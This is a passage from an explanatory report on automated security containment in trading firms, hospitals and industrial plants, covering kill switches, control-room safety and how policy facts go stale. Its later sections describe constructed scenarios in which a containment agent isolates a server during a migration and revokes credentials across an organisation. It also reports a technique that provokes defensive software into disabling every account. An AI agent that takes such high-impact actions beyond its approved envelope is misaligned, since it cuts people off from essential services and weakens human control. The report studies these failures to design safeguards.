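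Stopping new orders leaves open orders in place, and cancelling those still leaves the firm with its positions, meaning what it owns or owes from earlier trades. A firm normally limits the risk of a position by hedging, or making another trade that gains when the first one loses. It can't hedge without sending orders, so a complete stop is only safe for a firm whose positions already balance.

The hours when isolation is dangerous also differ between systems. A gateway matters most while the exchange is open, but a settlement link may matter more after the close, when payment deadlines approach. A policy that lets a security tool isolate any server at night could therefore suit the gateway but cause missed payments.

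### Cancel-on-disconnect and the kill switch

Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, a service that cancels a firm's open orders when the firm's connection to the exchange drops. The exchange usually detects a dropped connection when the gateway stops sending regular "heartbeat" messages. Some exchanges do not cancel orders meant to last several days.

The service monitors only the connection between the gateway and the exchange. If security software isolates the trading program or the risk engine, the gateway keeps sending heartbeats, so the orders stay open with nothing to adjust their prices.

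A kill switch cancels orders on command. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" at any or all venues. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it withdraw one faulty algorithm's orders and keep the rest. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective kill switch essential for adequate risk management.

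If a firm's own kill switch sends cancellations through the order gateway, isolating the gateway disables the kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) provides a fallback by requiring trading venues to operate their own kill switch and to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so. The member then has to send the request by another route, such as a telephone call.

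### Two venues and one isolated gateway

Suppose a firm trades the same share on two venues. It has bought 10,000 shares on venue A and sold 10,000 that it doesn't own on venue B, so gains on one side offset losses on the other. The share trades at €50, and the firm has an open order on A to buy 6,000 more at €49.50. If that order is filled, the trading program will immediately sell 6,000 on B.

Security software now isolates the gateway to venue A, which does not cancel the order. The price falls, the order trades at €49.50, and the trade report goes to a gateway that can't pass it on. A supervisor, alarmed by the outage, then tells the trading program to close all positions. The program buys back 10,000 shares on venue B but can't sell any on A.

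| Event | Shares on A | Shares on B | True net position | Firm's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before isolation | +10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The open order on A trades | +16,000 | −10,000 | +6,000 | 0 |
| The firm closes its position on B | +16,000 | 0 | +16,000 | +10,000 |

If the price has reached €48 when the supervisor steps in, the firm has lost €9,000 on the 6,000 extra shares (6,000 × €1.50). After it closes the position on B, every further fall of €1 costs €16,000. The gateway to B worked throughout, so the firm could have hedged by selling 6,000 shares there. It didn't, because it had no record of the trade on A.

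A safer procedure deals with the orders before the connection:

1. Block new orders from the gateway at a point the gateway doesn't control, such as the exchange or the firm's clearing broker.
2. Cancel every open order on A and wait for the exchange to confirm.
3. Obtain the final position on A from the exchange or the broker, and correct the firm's own record.
4. Isolate the gateway, then hedge any remaining difference on B.

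Suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 shares trade before the cancellation arrives. In the third step, the firm sees 12,000 shares on A and sells 2,000 on B to return to zero. If it had checked its position before cancelling, it would have missed those 2,000 shares.

In Cedar, the language of the hospital's rules, the permission could read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"containment",
  action == Action::"isolate",
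  resource
)
when {
  resource has assetClass &&
  resource.assetClass == "order gateway" &&
  context.newOrdersBlocked &&
  context.openOrders == 0 &&
  context.positionsConfirmed &&
  context.secondsSinceCheck <= 5
};
```

Cedar only checks these conditions, so another program has to carry out the first three steps. An order counts as open until the exchange confirms its cancellation. The count of open orders has to come from the exchange, because an attacker who controls the gateway could make the gateway report zero. A missing value here leads to a refusal, unlike the missing tag in the hospital's first prohibition.

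Exchanges normally confirm cancellations in well under a second, so the procedure should add little to the two minutes that the response at QNET took. The difficult case is when an attacker is using a gateway to send orders and the exchange is slow to answer. The firm could set a limit of, say, ten seconds, after which the software isolates the gateway anyway, asks the exchange to cancel the orders and calls a trader. This needs a second permission, because the one above still wouldn't allow the isolation. Isolation is the better default here because an attacker with live market access can cause losses far faster than a single order left open.

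### What the law asks for

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. If security software isolates the risk engine that performs those checks, the broker must either use a backup check or stop new orders, which would also block hedges.

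The EU's kill-switch rule requires a working route to the exchange when the firm most wants to withdraw, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) pushes firms towards cutting that route. Article 9(4) says financial firms' network management "may include implementing automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets" during a cyberattack. It also requires firms to design their network connections so that they can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to prevent contagion.

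DORA therefore requires firms to be able to cut connections but lets them choose whether to automate this. Other articles limit how firms should use that ability. Article 8 requires them to map the links and dependencies between their systems. Article 11 requires both arrangements that keep critical functions running and plans for containing incidents without delay. Article 12 requires central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, to have recovery plans that allow settlement on the scheduled date.

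A firm can comply with both DORA's article on isolation and the kill-switch article, because being able to cut a connection instantly does not oblige it to do so before cancelling its orders. But neither article specifies which step should come first. If the security team configures isolation and the trading desk configures the kill switch, each team can meet its own rule and isolation can still disable the kill switch. Both teams need to agree on the procedure for venue A.

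### Knight Capital: a limit that stopped nothing

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because of faulty trading software. No attacker or security tool was involved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed orders to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had since abandoned. On the eighth server, the setting still activated that function, which no longer registered when an order was complete and so kept sending more.

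The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. Those positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute.

The Knight account where the trades accumulated had a position limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The main monitoring program relied on people watching it, but it didn't display the limits they were supposed to compare with the positions, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

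While trading continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but the old function then started on those servers too. Disconnecting the router early would have prevented most of the loss, so a policy that never allowed disconnection would have been a mistake. After disconnecting it, Knight would still have needed another gateway to sell what it had already bought.

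### Citigroup: hard blocks, warnings and a missing total

Citigroup's mistaken order in London on 2 May 2022 was also a failure of trading controls. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's financial conduct regulator, traces what happened to the resulting basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
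|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks, which no trader could override, worked as configured. They capped each order at $2 billion and 200 million shares. But 349 orders of just under $2 billion each could have totalled almost $698 billion without breaking the value limit. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident.

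In London, the only control on baskets over $100 million was a warning that traders could override. It appeared in a single window with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's notice, 65 of the messages were hard blocks. The trader could dismiss all the others together, and did so without scrolling through them.

Missing market data made the mistake harder to notice. A data feed was unavailable, so the order system used −1 as the price of the index and displayed the basket's value as −58 million, close to what the trader expected. The basket warning also couldn't show a value. Other fields showed the correct total, and a final confirmation box displayed about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK". The official account gives no reason for the feed's outage. Security software that isolated such a feed could have the same effect, so a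 trading firm should set its order system to reject any basket it can't price.

The execution program sold the shares gradually, so only $1.4 billion had traded when the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. Citigroup lost $48 million. If the program had sent everything to the market at once, the trader would have had much less time to notice.

A containment policy that checks each isolation separately but sets no limit on the total can repeat the London desk's mistake. WWT, a technology services company, compares automated containment triggered by a bad detection to the US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales. A five-second halt in one futures market helped break that cycle. A trading firm could similarly let security software isolate one gateway, then require a fresh check of positions before it isolates another.

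### ION and ICBC: the cost of disconnection

ION and the US brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC disconnected systems to contain ransomware attacks in 2023, but the published accounts don't say that AI made those decisions.

ION's software processes derivatives trades for other firms. On 31 January, ION shut down access to some of its services after attackers took control of its servers, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. ION said it had disconnected all the affected servers, in a statement quoted in FinanceFeeds' *CFTC comments on ION Cleared Derivatives issues after Russian-linked hack*. The outage affected 42 clients, and some had to process trades by hand. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2023), said the incident was also affecting some firms' ability to send it data.

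Johnson (2023) explains in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* that many firms relied on ION for back-office processing and settlement of derivatives. When ION's servers went offline, these clients were effectively isolated, and no rule about their own machines could have kept ION's servers online. A client's dependency map therefore has to include its suppliers, as DORA also requires of EU firms.

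The attack on ICBC Financial Services on 8 November disrupted the market for US government bonds. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the firm said it immediately "disconnected and isolated impacted systems". Cybersecurity Dive also cites a Bloomberg report that a messenger carried settlement details on a USB stick. According to Banking Dive's account of the SEC's findings, the attackers had encrypted data and programs, and suspending connections hampered the firm's trading.

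ICBC's trades still had to settle, but bonds arrived with no money to pay for them, according to The Stack's *US Treasury confirms $9 billion ICBC ransomware impact*. Reuters' *Inside Wall Street's scramble after ICBC hack* reports that this caused a $9 billion overdraft at BNY Mellon, the only settlement agent for these bonds, whose staff cleared trades one by one. People familiar with the matter told the NZ Herald that ICBC's parent company provided $9 billion to cover the unsettled trades. This was emergency funding, so it doesn't mean ICBC lost that amount.

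As with ransomware in hospitals, the figures don't separate the effects of the attack from those of the response. ICBC couldn't have used its encrypted programs even if it had left every machine connected. Isolation may also have kept the attack from reaching other firms. But the $9 billion indicates roughly how much a mid-sized firm may owe when its settlement systems stop. The credit-rating company Moody's, quoted by Investment Executive, attributed the limited wider damage partly to ICBC's financial strength. A smaller parent company might not have been able to provide the money in time.

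BNY also cut its electronic connection to ICBC, and the NZ Herald reported that it did not plan to restore the link until a third party had vouched for ICBC's systems. Releasing every isolated computer would not by itself have let ICBC settle electronically. A trading firm can prepare by arranging emergency credit and a manual way to send settlement instructions, and by agreeing with its settlement bank on what evidence the bank will need to reconnect it.

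## Isolation in industrial plants

A physical process keeps going after security software disconnects the computer that supervises it. A tank keeps filling, and a chemical reaction goes on releasing heat until its ingredients run out. The danger depends partly on where in the plant's network the software cuts the connection.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers usually describe a plant's networks with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels. One version appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and allied agencies. Level 0 contains the sensors, valves and motors. Level 1 contains the controllers, which read the sensors and adjust the valves. Level 2 is supervisory control, including the operator stations where people watch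 the process and give commands. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business network.

Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, typically with its own sensors, logic and valves. It acts only when the process crosses a dangerous limit, for example by closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high.

Operators have a loss of view when they can no longer see the true state of the process, and a loss of control when they can no longer change it. IEC 62443, the main international series of standards on security for industrial control systems, adds loss of protection, when the safety system can't act. These losses can happen separately. For example, if a screen freezes, the operator may still be able to send commands but will choose them based on old readings.

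| Link that software cuts | What people lose | What usually continues |
|---|---|---|
| Business network to plant | Orders, schedules and reports | Production, until it needs a new order |
| Site-wide systems to operator stations | Recipes and past measurements | The current batch |
| All operator stations to controllers | View and control from the control room | The controllers, with their last settings |
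| One controller to the others | The readings and signals they share | Whatever that controller can run by itself |
| Safety system to operator stations | Sight of the safety system's status | Automatic protection, if it has its own wiring |

### Why disconnecting or shutting down can be unsafe

Suppose a vessel holds 10 tonnes of liquid at 80 °C, in which a reaction releases 200 kilowatts of heat. The vessel becomes dangerous at 110 °C, so a pump circulates cooling water around it. The pump's controller stops the pump if it loses the signal from a second controller. That is a sensible default for many pumps, but here cutting the pump controller's network link also stops the cooling.

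If each kilogram takes 2 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C, the temperature rises at first by 0.6 °C a minute. At that rate, it would take 50 minutes to reach 110 °C. But most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the heat output doubles with every 10 °C, the time is:

t = 10 ÷ (0.6 × ln 2) × (1 − 2⁻³) ≈ 21 minutes

The calculation leaves out heat lost through the walls and ingredients used up, both of which would give staff more time. Suppose they need five minutes to notice the problem, eight to reach the pump and three to restart it by hand, for a total of 16 minutes. If a smaller night crew needs 12 minutes to reach the pump, it finishes with only one minute left.

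Shutting a plant down doesn't necessarily make it safe. In a chemical reactor that needs cooling, closing the feed valves keeps new ingredients out, but those already in the vessel go on reacting, so the cooling has to stay on. A conveyor belt, by contrast, is usually safe when it stops. A policy that lets software "shut down safely" therefore has to define the safe state for each process.

A nuclear reactor has the same problem because its fuel keeps producing heat, called decay heat, after the chain reaction stops. Unit 2 of the Hatch plant in Georgia lost shutdown cooling flow in March 1994, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1994) sent inspectors to review the incident.

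### Two accounts of the Hatch shutdown

The same unit shut down automatically on 7 March 2008. Krebs (2008) reported in the Washington Post that an engineer had updated software on a computer on the plant's business network, which monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a primary control system. The update synchronised data between the two systems. According to that report, it reset data on the control system, safety systems interpreted the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor stayed shut down for 48 hours.

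The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) includes the plant's own notice from that afternoon, which describes a real fall in water level. The reactor was at full power when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water it boils off. It shut down automatically when the level fell to 3 inches above the instruments' zero mark. Two backup pumping systems started when the level reached 35 inches below zero. It fell to about 60 inches below zero, still some 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before the pumps restored it.

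The notice doesn't mention software and says the cause of the feedwater loss was still under investigation. The two accounts would be consistent if the data reset interrupted the feedwater and the safety system then reacted to a real drop in water level, but neither establishes this. It is therefore doubtful that the shutdown happened because the safety system treated missing data as low water, as the popular version claims. Krebs's report is better evidence that work on a business computer can disturb a plant connected to it. Isolating such a computer could do the same, so staff should first check what the control system does when the data stops.

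The notice also shows that staff may need control after a shutdown. The flow from one backup system began to oscillate and settled only after operators took manual control. Operators also had to remove the decay heat, which they did by sending steam past the turbine to the condenser. A policy that relaxed its limits as soon as a reactor shut down would have done so during this work. Neither account indicates that an attacker, security tool or AI took part in the events at Hatch.

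### Rules for three actions

A plant could set these conditions for three common containment actions:

| Action | Software may act alone if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Block a remote vendor session | The vendor isn't running equipment for the plant, and no approved change to a controller is in progress | It alerts the engineer supervising the vendor |
| Isolate an operator station | Two other stations can see and command the same equipment, the process is steady, and software has isolated no other station during this shift | It asks the shift supervisor |
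| Cut a controller's network | The equipment is empty, cold and switched off, and nobody is working on it | It blocks changes to the controller's program and calls the shift supervisor |

The vendor session is the best candidate for automatic isolation, because the plant can usually run without the vendor for a few hours. According to 24x7 Magazine, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends sending remote access through a hardened computer, called a jump host, in a buffer zone between networks. Software can end the session at the jump host without touching anything inside the plant.

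The exception for a change in progress exists because breaking the connection could leave a controller with half a program. Some controllers keep the old program until the new one has fully arrived, but plant staff have to check this for each model. An attacker using a stolen vendor account could also be making the change, so the exception should apply only to changes that plant staff have approved and an engineer is watching. Software can immediately block any other attempt to change a controller.

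Operator stations have a minimum number, like the hospital's minimum of two imaging terminals, but a station counts only if it passes two tests. It must read a current value from the controllers, which shows that operators can see the process, and get confirmation of a harmless test command, which shows that they can control it. Operators also need more stations during a start-up or an alarm than during steady running. The limit of one isolation per shift stops the software from isolating one station after another when the same false alarm appears on every screen.

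A running controller is the worst candidate for automatic isolation. Software could safely cut its network if the controller can hold its process steady alone, or if staff can take over by hand in time, but the plant would have to confirm this for each controller. During the day, staff could take over the vessel above with five minutes to spare. That margin is too thin to rely on, because the times for noticing and walking are guesses until somebody measures them.

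Blocking only changes to a controller's program still lets readings and operators' commands through. An attacker cannot rewrite the controller's logic but can still send an ordinary command to open a valve. The plant then depends on its safety system to limit the damage, so the attacker must not be able to reach that system too. According to 24x7 Magazine, the 2026 guide suggests using segmentation to separate control systems from safety systems. The safety system can serve as the simple trusted backup that runtime assurance needs, although it reacts to pressure and temperature rather than to the intrusion itself.

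These rules also have to cover tools that never send the controller a command. If Microsoft Defender runs on every operator station and contains a controller, the stations block traffic to and from it. Staff can then no longer monitor or control it, even though Defender hasn't broken any rule about isolating controllers. The plant can prevent this by exempting the controllers' addresses, but Defender then won't contain a controller that has been compromised.

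### A constructed case: an attack on a substation

Yazdinejad and colleagues apply similar limits to an electricity grid in an "intentionally stylized" scenario, which is neither a record of an attack nor a test of a product. In the scenario, a defence system monitors the network of a substation, where equipment switches power between lines and changes its voltage. The system detects apparently malicious commands to the protection relays, which disconnect a line when they measure an electrical fault, and classifies the commands as a high-confidence threat.

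Within milliseconds, the system isolates the affected parts of the network, reroutes supervisory traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. It may do this without approval because these are network measures within predefined limits. It may not change the relays' protection logic or operate physical switches unless a person authorises it, because a wrong relay setting could leave a fault connected or cut power to customers who had no fault.

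The distinction between network and physical measures is easy to enforce, but it doesn't separate harmless actions from harmful ones. Isolating part of a substation's network may leave the relays working while the grid's control room loses its view of the substation. Staff could then miss an overloaded power line. Yazdinejad and colleagues partly address this by requiring the system to involve a person when an action approaches a safety margin or affects another operator. To do this, the system needs an estimate of the grid's electrical state as well as data on its network traffic.

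The paper also argues that a grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, faster than a person could decide. Relays already react to electrical faults at about that speed without AI. The case for cutting a network link that quickly is weaker, and the paper gives no measurements to support it. In many attacks, a limit that gave an operator a minute to object might do little harm.

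### Colonial Pipeline: stopping the plant to protect it

A person, not an AI, ordered the best-known shutdown after an attack on business systems. On 7 May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told a Senate committee in June that a control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline to stop, to keep the malware from spreading to the control systems. The company began restarting the pipeline on 12 May.

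Stopping the pipeline was physically much safer than stopping the heated vessel would be, because fuel can sit in a pipe. The shutdown harmed customers, as petrol stations ran out of fuel. This was effective isolation on a large scale, since the attackers hit office computers and the service stopped because staff couldn't be sure the damage would end there.

A firm that trusts the boundary between its business and plant networks can cut the link between them and keep the plant running. Software could do this automatically if the plant had recently run for a set period without the business network. Without that evidence, the cut might stop production anyway, for example because the loading bay can't release a tanker without an order number. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Colonial could have kept pumping after such a cut, and the supervisor had to decide within about an hour after the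 ransom note was found.

### What the guidance allows

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary principles that cover AI in plants generally, rather than isolation in particular. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) when no human is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

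Whether an isolation counts as active control or a safety decision depends on which connection is cut. Ending a vendor's session usually doesn't change what a controller does, but cutting the pump controller's network connection does, so on a cautious reading a person should approve that step.

The principles also affect how an AI tool could isolate a system. They list autonomous defence for both office and plant systems among their examples for the business levels of the Purdue Model. But they recommend pushing data out of the plant to AI systems without giving those systems persistent access back in. A tool set up this way can analyse plant data and recommend an isolation, but it has no permanent connection through which to isolate an operator station. As an alternative, the principles allow a broker between the two sides, which plant staff could run as an enforcement point.

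Older standards cover plant safety and operation. IEC 62443 requires control systems to keep their essential functions, including view, control and protection, when the network boundary around them is closed. It therefore supports cutting the link to the business network, provided that the plant can run without it. IEC 61511 covers the design of safety instrumented systems in the process industries and requires an assessment of their security risks. NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82, advises operators to weigh any security measure against its effects on safety and availability. None of the three lists which plant devices software may isolate by itself. Yazdinejad and colleagues add that IEC 62443 assumes operators will coordinate a response in sequence, whereas automated containment acts without waiting for that coordination.

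CISA and its partners also want AI-enabled processes to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. In the heated vessel example, the plant's safety depends on those skills because somebody has to restart the pump at the machine within the 21 minutes.

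## When the policy's information is stale, missing or planted

Suppose a plant moves one of its three operator stations from the control room to a training room, and nobody records the move. The station still reads values from the controllers and sends commands, so it passes both of the plant's tests for a working station. When security software requests permission to isolate one of the two stations left in the control room, the enforcement point counts two other working stations and permits it. The operators then have only one station for running the process. The rule was sensible and the enforcement point applied it correctly, but its information about where the stations were was out of date.

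### How the facts go wrong

The recorded role of an asset goes out of date when somebody gives the machine a new job. Suppose a hospital has 300 workstations, 100 of them change roles each year, and the inventory team checks every record once in 90 days. The team discovers each change 45 days late on average, so about 12 workstations have the wrong role on record at any moment (100 × 45 ÷ 365). A wrong role can distort the response to an alert. Microsoft regards any alert on a critical system, such as a domain controller, as far more significant than usual, because these systems have less routine activity.

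If a machine's behaviour doesn't fit its recorded role, the record is probably stale. For example, a machine listed as an office workstation that accepts connections from forty other computers probably has a different role. The hospital can compare recorded roles with network traffic every night, and store the date somebody last confirmed each role. Once that date is more than 90 days old, the enforcement point should treat the role as unknown.

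Unrecorded maintenance is a problem because administrators and attackers do many of the same things. Cohesity's *Defending Microsoft Entra ID* recommends treating it as an incident when anyone is made a top-level administrator outside a known change window. The rule is reasonable, but it would also flag an engineer who was given those rights for an urgent repair that nobody had put on the calendar.

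According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, organisations around the world rushed to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on 21 October 2026. CISA urged them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. A hospital that starts such work the same day may not update its change calendar first.

People also mistake faults for attacks. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* says that outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 led to speculation about cyberattacks. The affected companies and authorities found no evidence of an attack, and IBTimes UK lists causes such as a network change, an internal update and a software bug.

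Maintenance usually comes from a known deployment tool and reaches machines in a planned order. This pattern helps identify maintenance but doesn't prove it, because attackers use the same tools. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which the intruder used Group Policy, which distributes settings to an organisation's Windows computers, to disable Defender's protections and then distribute ransomware. A safer approach is to require a calendar entry, approved by a second person, that lists the machines, accounts and hours involved. The deployment tool sends this entry to the enforcement point before work starts. Work without an entry counts as suspicious even if it comes from the usual tool. However, the extra approval delays urgent repairs.

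That attack also shows the danger of missing telemetry, the data that sensors send to the security service. If an attacker disables the sensors first, the alerts may stop just before the encryption starts. Some machines never send telemetry. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes an attacker who obtained a domain administrator's credentials, possibly through computers that Defender did not cover.

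Missing telemetry is most suspicious when other equipment shows that the machine is still running, for example if a network switch is carrying traffic from a computer whose sensor has stopped reporting. Each sensor should send a regular heartbeat, so that the enforcement point can mark the facts from that sensor as unknown when the heartbeat stops. Staff should get an alert if many sensors stop together. To find machines that never had a sensor, the hospital needs a list of active network addresses to compare with its list of sensors.

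Dependencies can change without any machine changing its role. Suppose an engineer switches the hospital's image archive from login server A to login server B, but the dependency map still shows A. The checker protects A but lets software isolate B, and doctors lose access to scans. The hospital can catch such mistakes by rebuilding the map from network traffic every week and checking for connections that the old map doesn't include. Until somebody has explained an unexpected connection, software should need approval to isolate the server at either end.

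However, traffic only reveals dependencies that are in use. A backup login server may receive no traffic until the main one fails. According to IBTimes UK, one of the November outages happened when a network change at Microsoft exposed a defect in a fix that the company had begun deploying over the summer. A map of ordinary traffic probably wouldn't have revealed that defect either.

Finally, two sources can disagree about the same fact. Many organisations keep accounts in their own directory and copy them to Microsoft's cloud directory. Huntress, a security company, said in an announcement that more than 47% of accounts are set up this way. It found that disabling only the cloud copy was not enough, because synchronisation often re-enabled the account. A policy that relied on the cloud record could treat an account as disabled shortly before it became active again.

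This problem shows up as an account that returns to its old state or has a different status in each directory. ThreatDefence's *Solving AD-Synced Identity Containment Challenge* recommends ending the user's cloud sessions and disabling the account in the organisation's own directory, which then passes the change to the cloud. The general remedy is to choose one authoritative source for each fact, make changes there, and read the result back from every copy. *Harnessing Entra ID Snapshots* (2025) proposes saving the state of all accounts on a schedule so that investigators can compare accounts before and after a compromise. A snapshot can also help settle a disagreement between directories if it is recent enough.

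If the schedule shows an empty catheterisation room but the monitoring application is receiving readings, and nobody can find out in time which is right, the software should act as if a patient is there.

### A migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues use their two constructed scenarios to show how auditors could judge a harmful containment action. In the bulk-migration scenario, the agent isolates the application server, ends open sessions and freezes a service principal (an account that programs use to sign in).

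This case passes three of the audit's four parts. Investigators have at least 95% of the required evidence, a qualified person could have intervened within the time limit, and staff had rehearsed the rollback. The case fails only because the operator's envelope did not include the migration window. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, these results follow from the scenario's assumptions. They do not measure a deployed system. The case shows that software can cause an outage even when an operator meets most of the framework's conditions.

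Suppose the migration runs from 22:00 to 02:00, and the team recorded it only in a ticket system that the enforcement point can't read. At 22:40, the agent asks to isolate the server:

| Decision | Facts available | Recorded window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime check at 22:40 | The policy's own records | Normal operation | Permitted |
| Audit the next morning | The same records and the migration ticket | Migration | Outside the envelope |

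The runtime check could not have prevented the breach because only the auditors have the ticket. They can use it to find the breach, and better logging would help them reconstruct the mistake, but logging would not have given the runtime check the missing information.

The paper's fallback to advice works if the calendar stops responding or its last update is too old. It fails if the calendar is working but the migration team never filed an entry, because the enforcement point then receives a recent, correctly formatted answer that is wrong. A regular "no changes planned" message lets the enforcement point distinguish an empty calendar from a broken one, but it can't reveal a missing entry.

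Kang and colleagues would also suspend automatic containment after repeated false positives on the same class of critical asset, but that could only prevent later outages. Their requirement for two independent signs of ransomware could have prevented this outage without a calendar.

A record of the server's role might also have prevented the isolation. In the paper's example of a company policy, two people must approve isolating a customer-facing service. If the inventory had identified the server as part of such a service, that policy would have stopped automatic isolation with or without a migration. A server's role usually changes less often than the work people do on it, so operators should base their most important prohibitions on roles and use time windows for finer decisions.

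The scenario also shows how easily an operator can put an action in the wrong category. Kang and colleagues classify the whole response as reversible automation, meaning that staff can undo it within a set time. But in their definitions, freezing the service principal of a critical program is an example of high-impact automation, which requires authorisation beforehand and review afterwards. An operator who copied the scenario's classification would apply weaker conditions to the freeze than the framework requires.

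### Clock drift mistaken for an attack on logins

One-time sign-in codes like those in the clock-drift scenario typically change every 30 seconds, and a server often accepts the current code, the one before it and the one after it. If the phone that generates the codes is 45 seconds ahead of the server, about half of the correctly entered codes fail. If the phone is a minute or more ahead, they all fail.

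The agent mistakes the failures for credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services, and revokes many credentials at once. The revocation fails the audit because the envelope did not cover maintenance that disturbs clocks and because the agent alerted a person only after it had acted. Kang and colleagues also find that nobody had tested the agent with drifting clocks.

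The organisation could have noticed the mistake by comparing the login server's clock with an outside time source, which takes less than a second. It could also have checked the pattern of failures. With clock drift, people enter correct passwords on their usual computers and only the codes fail, whereas credential stuffing usually produces many wrong passwords, often from unfamiliar addresses.

Kang and colleagues would not let the agent carry out organisation-wide revocation. Any other high-impact action on accounts would need approval from both a security supervisor and the person responsible for the login system. If the clocks disagree or a maintenance flag is active, the agent would have to halt or only give advice. It could still propose milder measures, such as slowing repeated sign-in attempts, blocking particular sources or requiring an additional sign-in step. During clock drift,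 legitimate users will fail the additional step too if it relies on another time-based code.

Software can measure a clock difference without anyone recording it, so this remedy is more dependable than one that needs a calendar entry. But an attacker who can change a clock or set the maintenance flag could stop the agent from acting and then try stolen passwords.

### Choosing a default for unknown facts

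Every policy needs a default for when it can't obtain a fact:

| Default | If an outage removes the fact | If an attacker removes the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse automatic action | Services stay available, but automated defence stops | The attacker continues until a person or another tool intervenes |
| Act automatically | Software may interrupt healthy systems | Software can still contain the attack, but may also interrupt essential work |

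If security software refuses to act when a fact is missing, automated defence works only while the change calendar and every other source the policy requires are available. An attacker may find it easier to disable a poorly protected calendar server than the security software. If the software is instead allowed to act when facts are missing, an attacker who wants to cause an outage can remove the facts and then trigger an alert.

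A missing fact can also change how likely an alert is to be real. Suppose half of a company's ransomware alerts are real. Attackers disable the calendar in half of the real attacks, and it fails by chance in 1% of the false alarms. An alert that arrives without calendar data then has a 98% chance of being real. Suppose instead that maintenance causes most of the false alarms and disables the calendar in half of them, while the calendar fails in only 1% of attacks. The chance falls to 2%. These numbers are invented, and few organisations have enough incidents to estimate their own. Attackers can also change their behaviour once they learn the default.

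The sensible default therefore depends on the system. For an ordinary office workstation, isolating it is usually better, because losing one computer for an hour does limited harm. For a catheterisation monitor or a running plant controller, the software should refuse to isolate it and immediately call a person. That call should not depend on the system that was supposed to supply the missing fact.

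A hospital can also let the enforcement point use the last known value for a short time, so that a brief fault doesn't disable automated defence and an attacker has to block updates for longer before the default applies. A workstation's role may still be reliable after a day without an update, but a signal that no procedure is in progress may be wrong after a minute.

Milder actions can reduce the harm from either kind of mistake. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks recommends reducing a user's privileges or requiring a stronger sign-in while analysts investigate, because isolating computers or disabling accounts is very disruptive when a detection is wrong. His company sells software that applies these milder restrictions. The approach suits a suspicious account on an office computer, but it won't stop malware that needs only ordinary user rights.

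### An experiment that disabled every account

An attacker can also trigger the defence with false signals. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) describes a technique in which attackers deliberately cause high-confidence detections so that defensive software cuts off the organisation's own access. He built a test environment with 18 accounts and simulated an intruder working by hand through several of them, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). CSO Online reports that Microsoft Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator, which made the domain inaccessible.

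The experiment tested disabling accounts, not isolating devices, although CSO Online reported it in an article about Defender's isolation feature. The result directly shows that disabling accounts can amount to isolation, but it does not show that an attacker could make Defender isolate every workstation.

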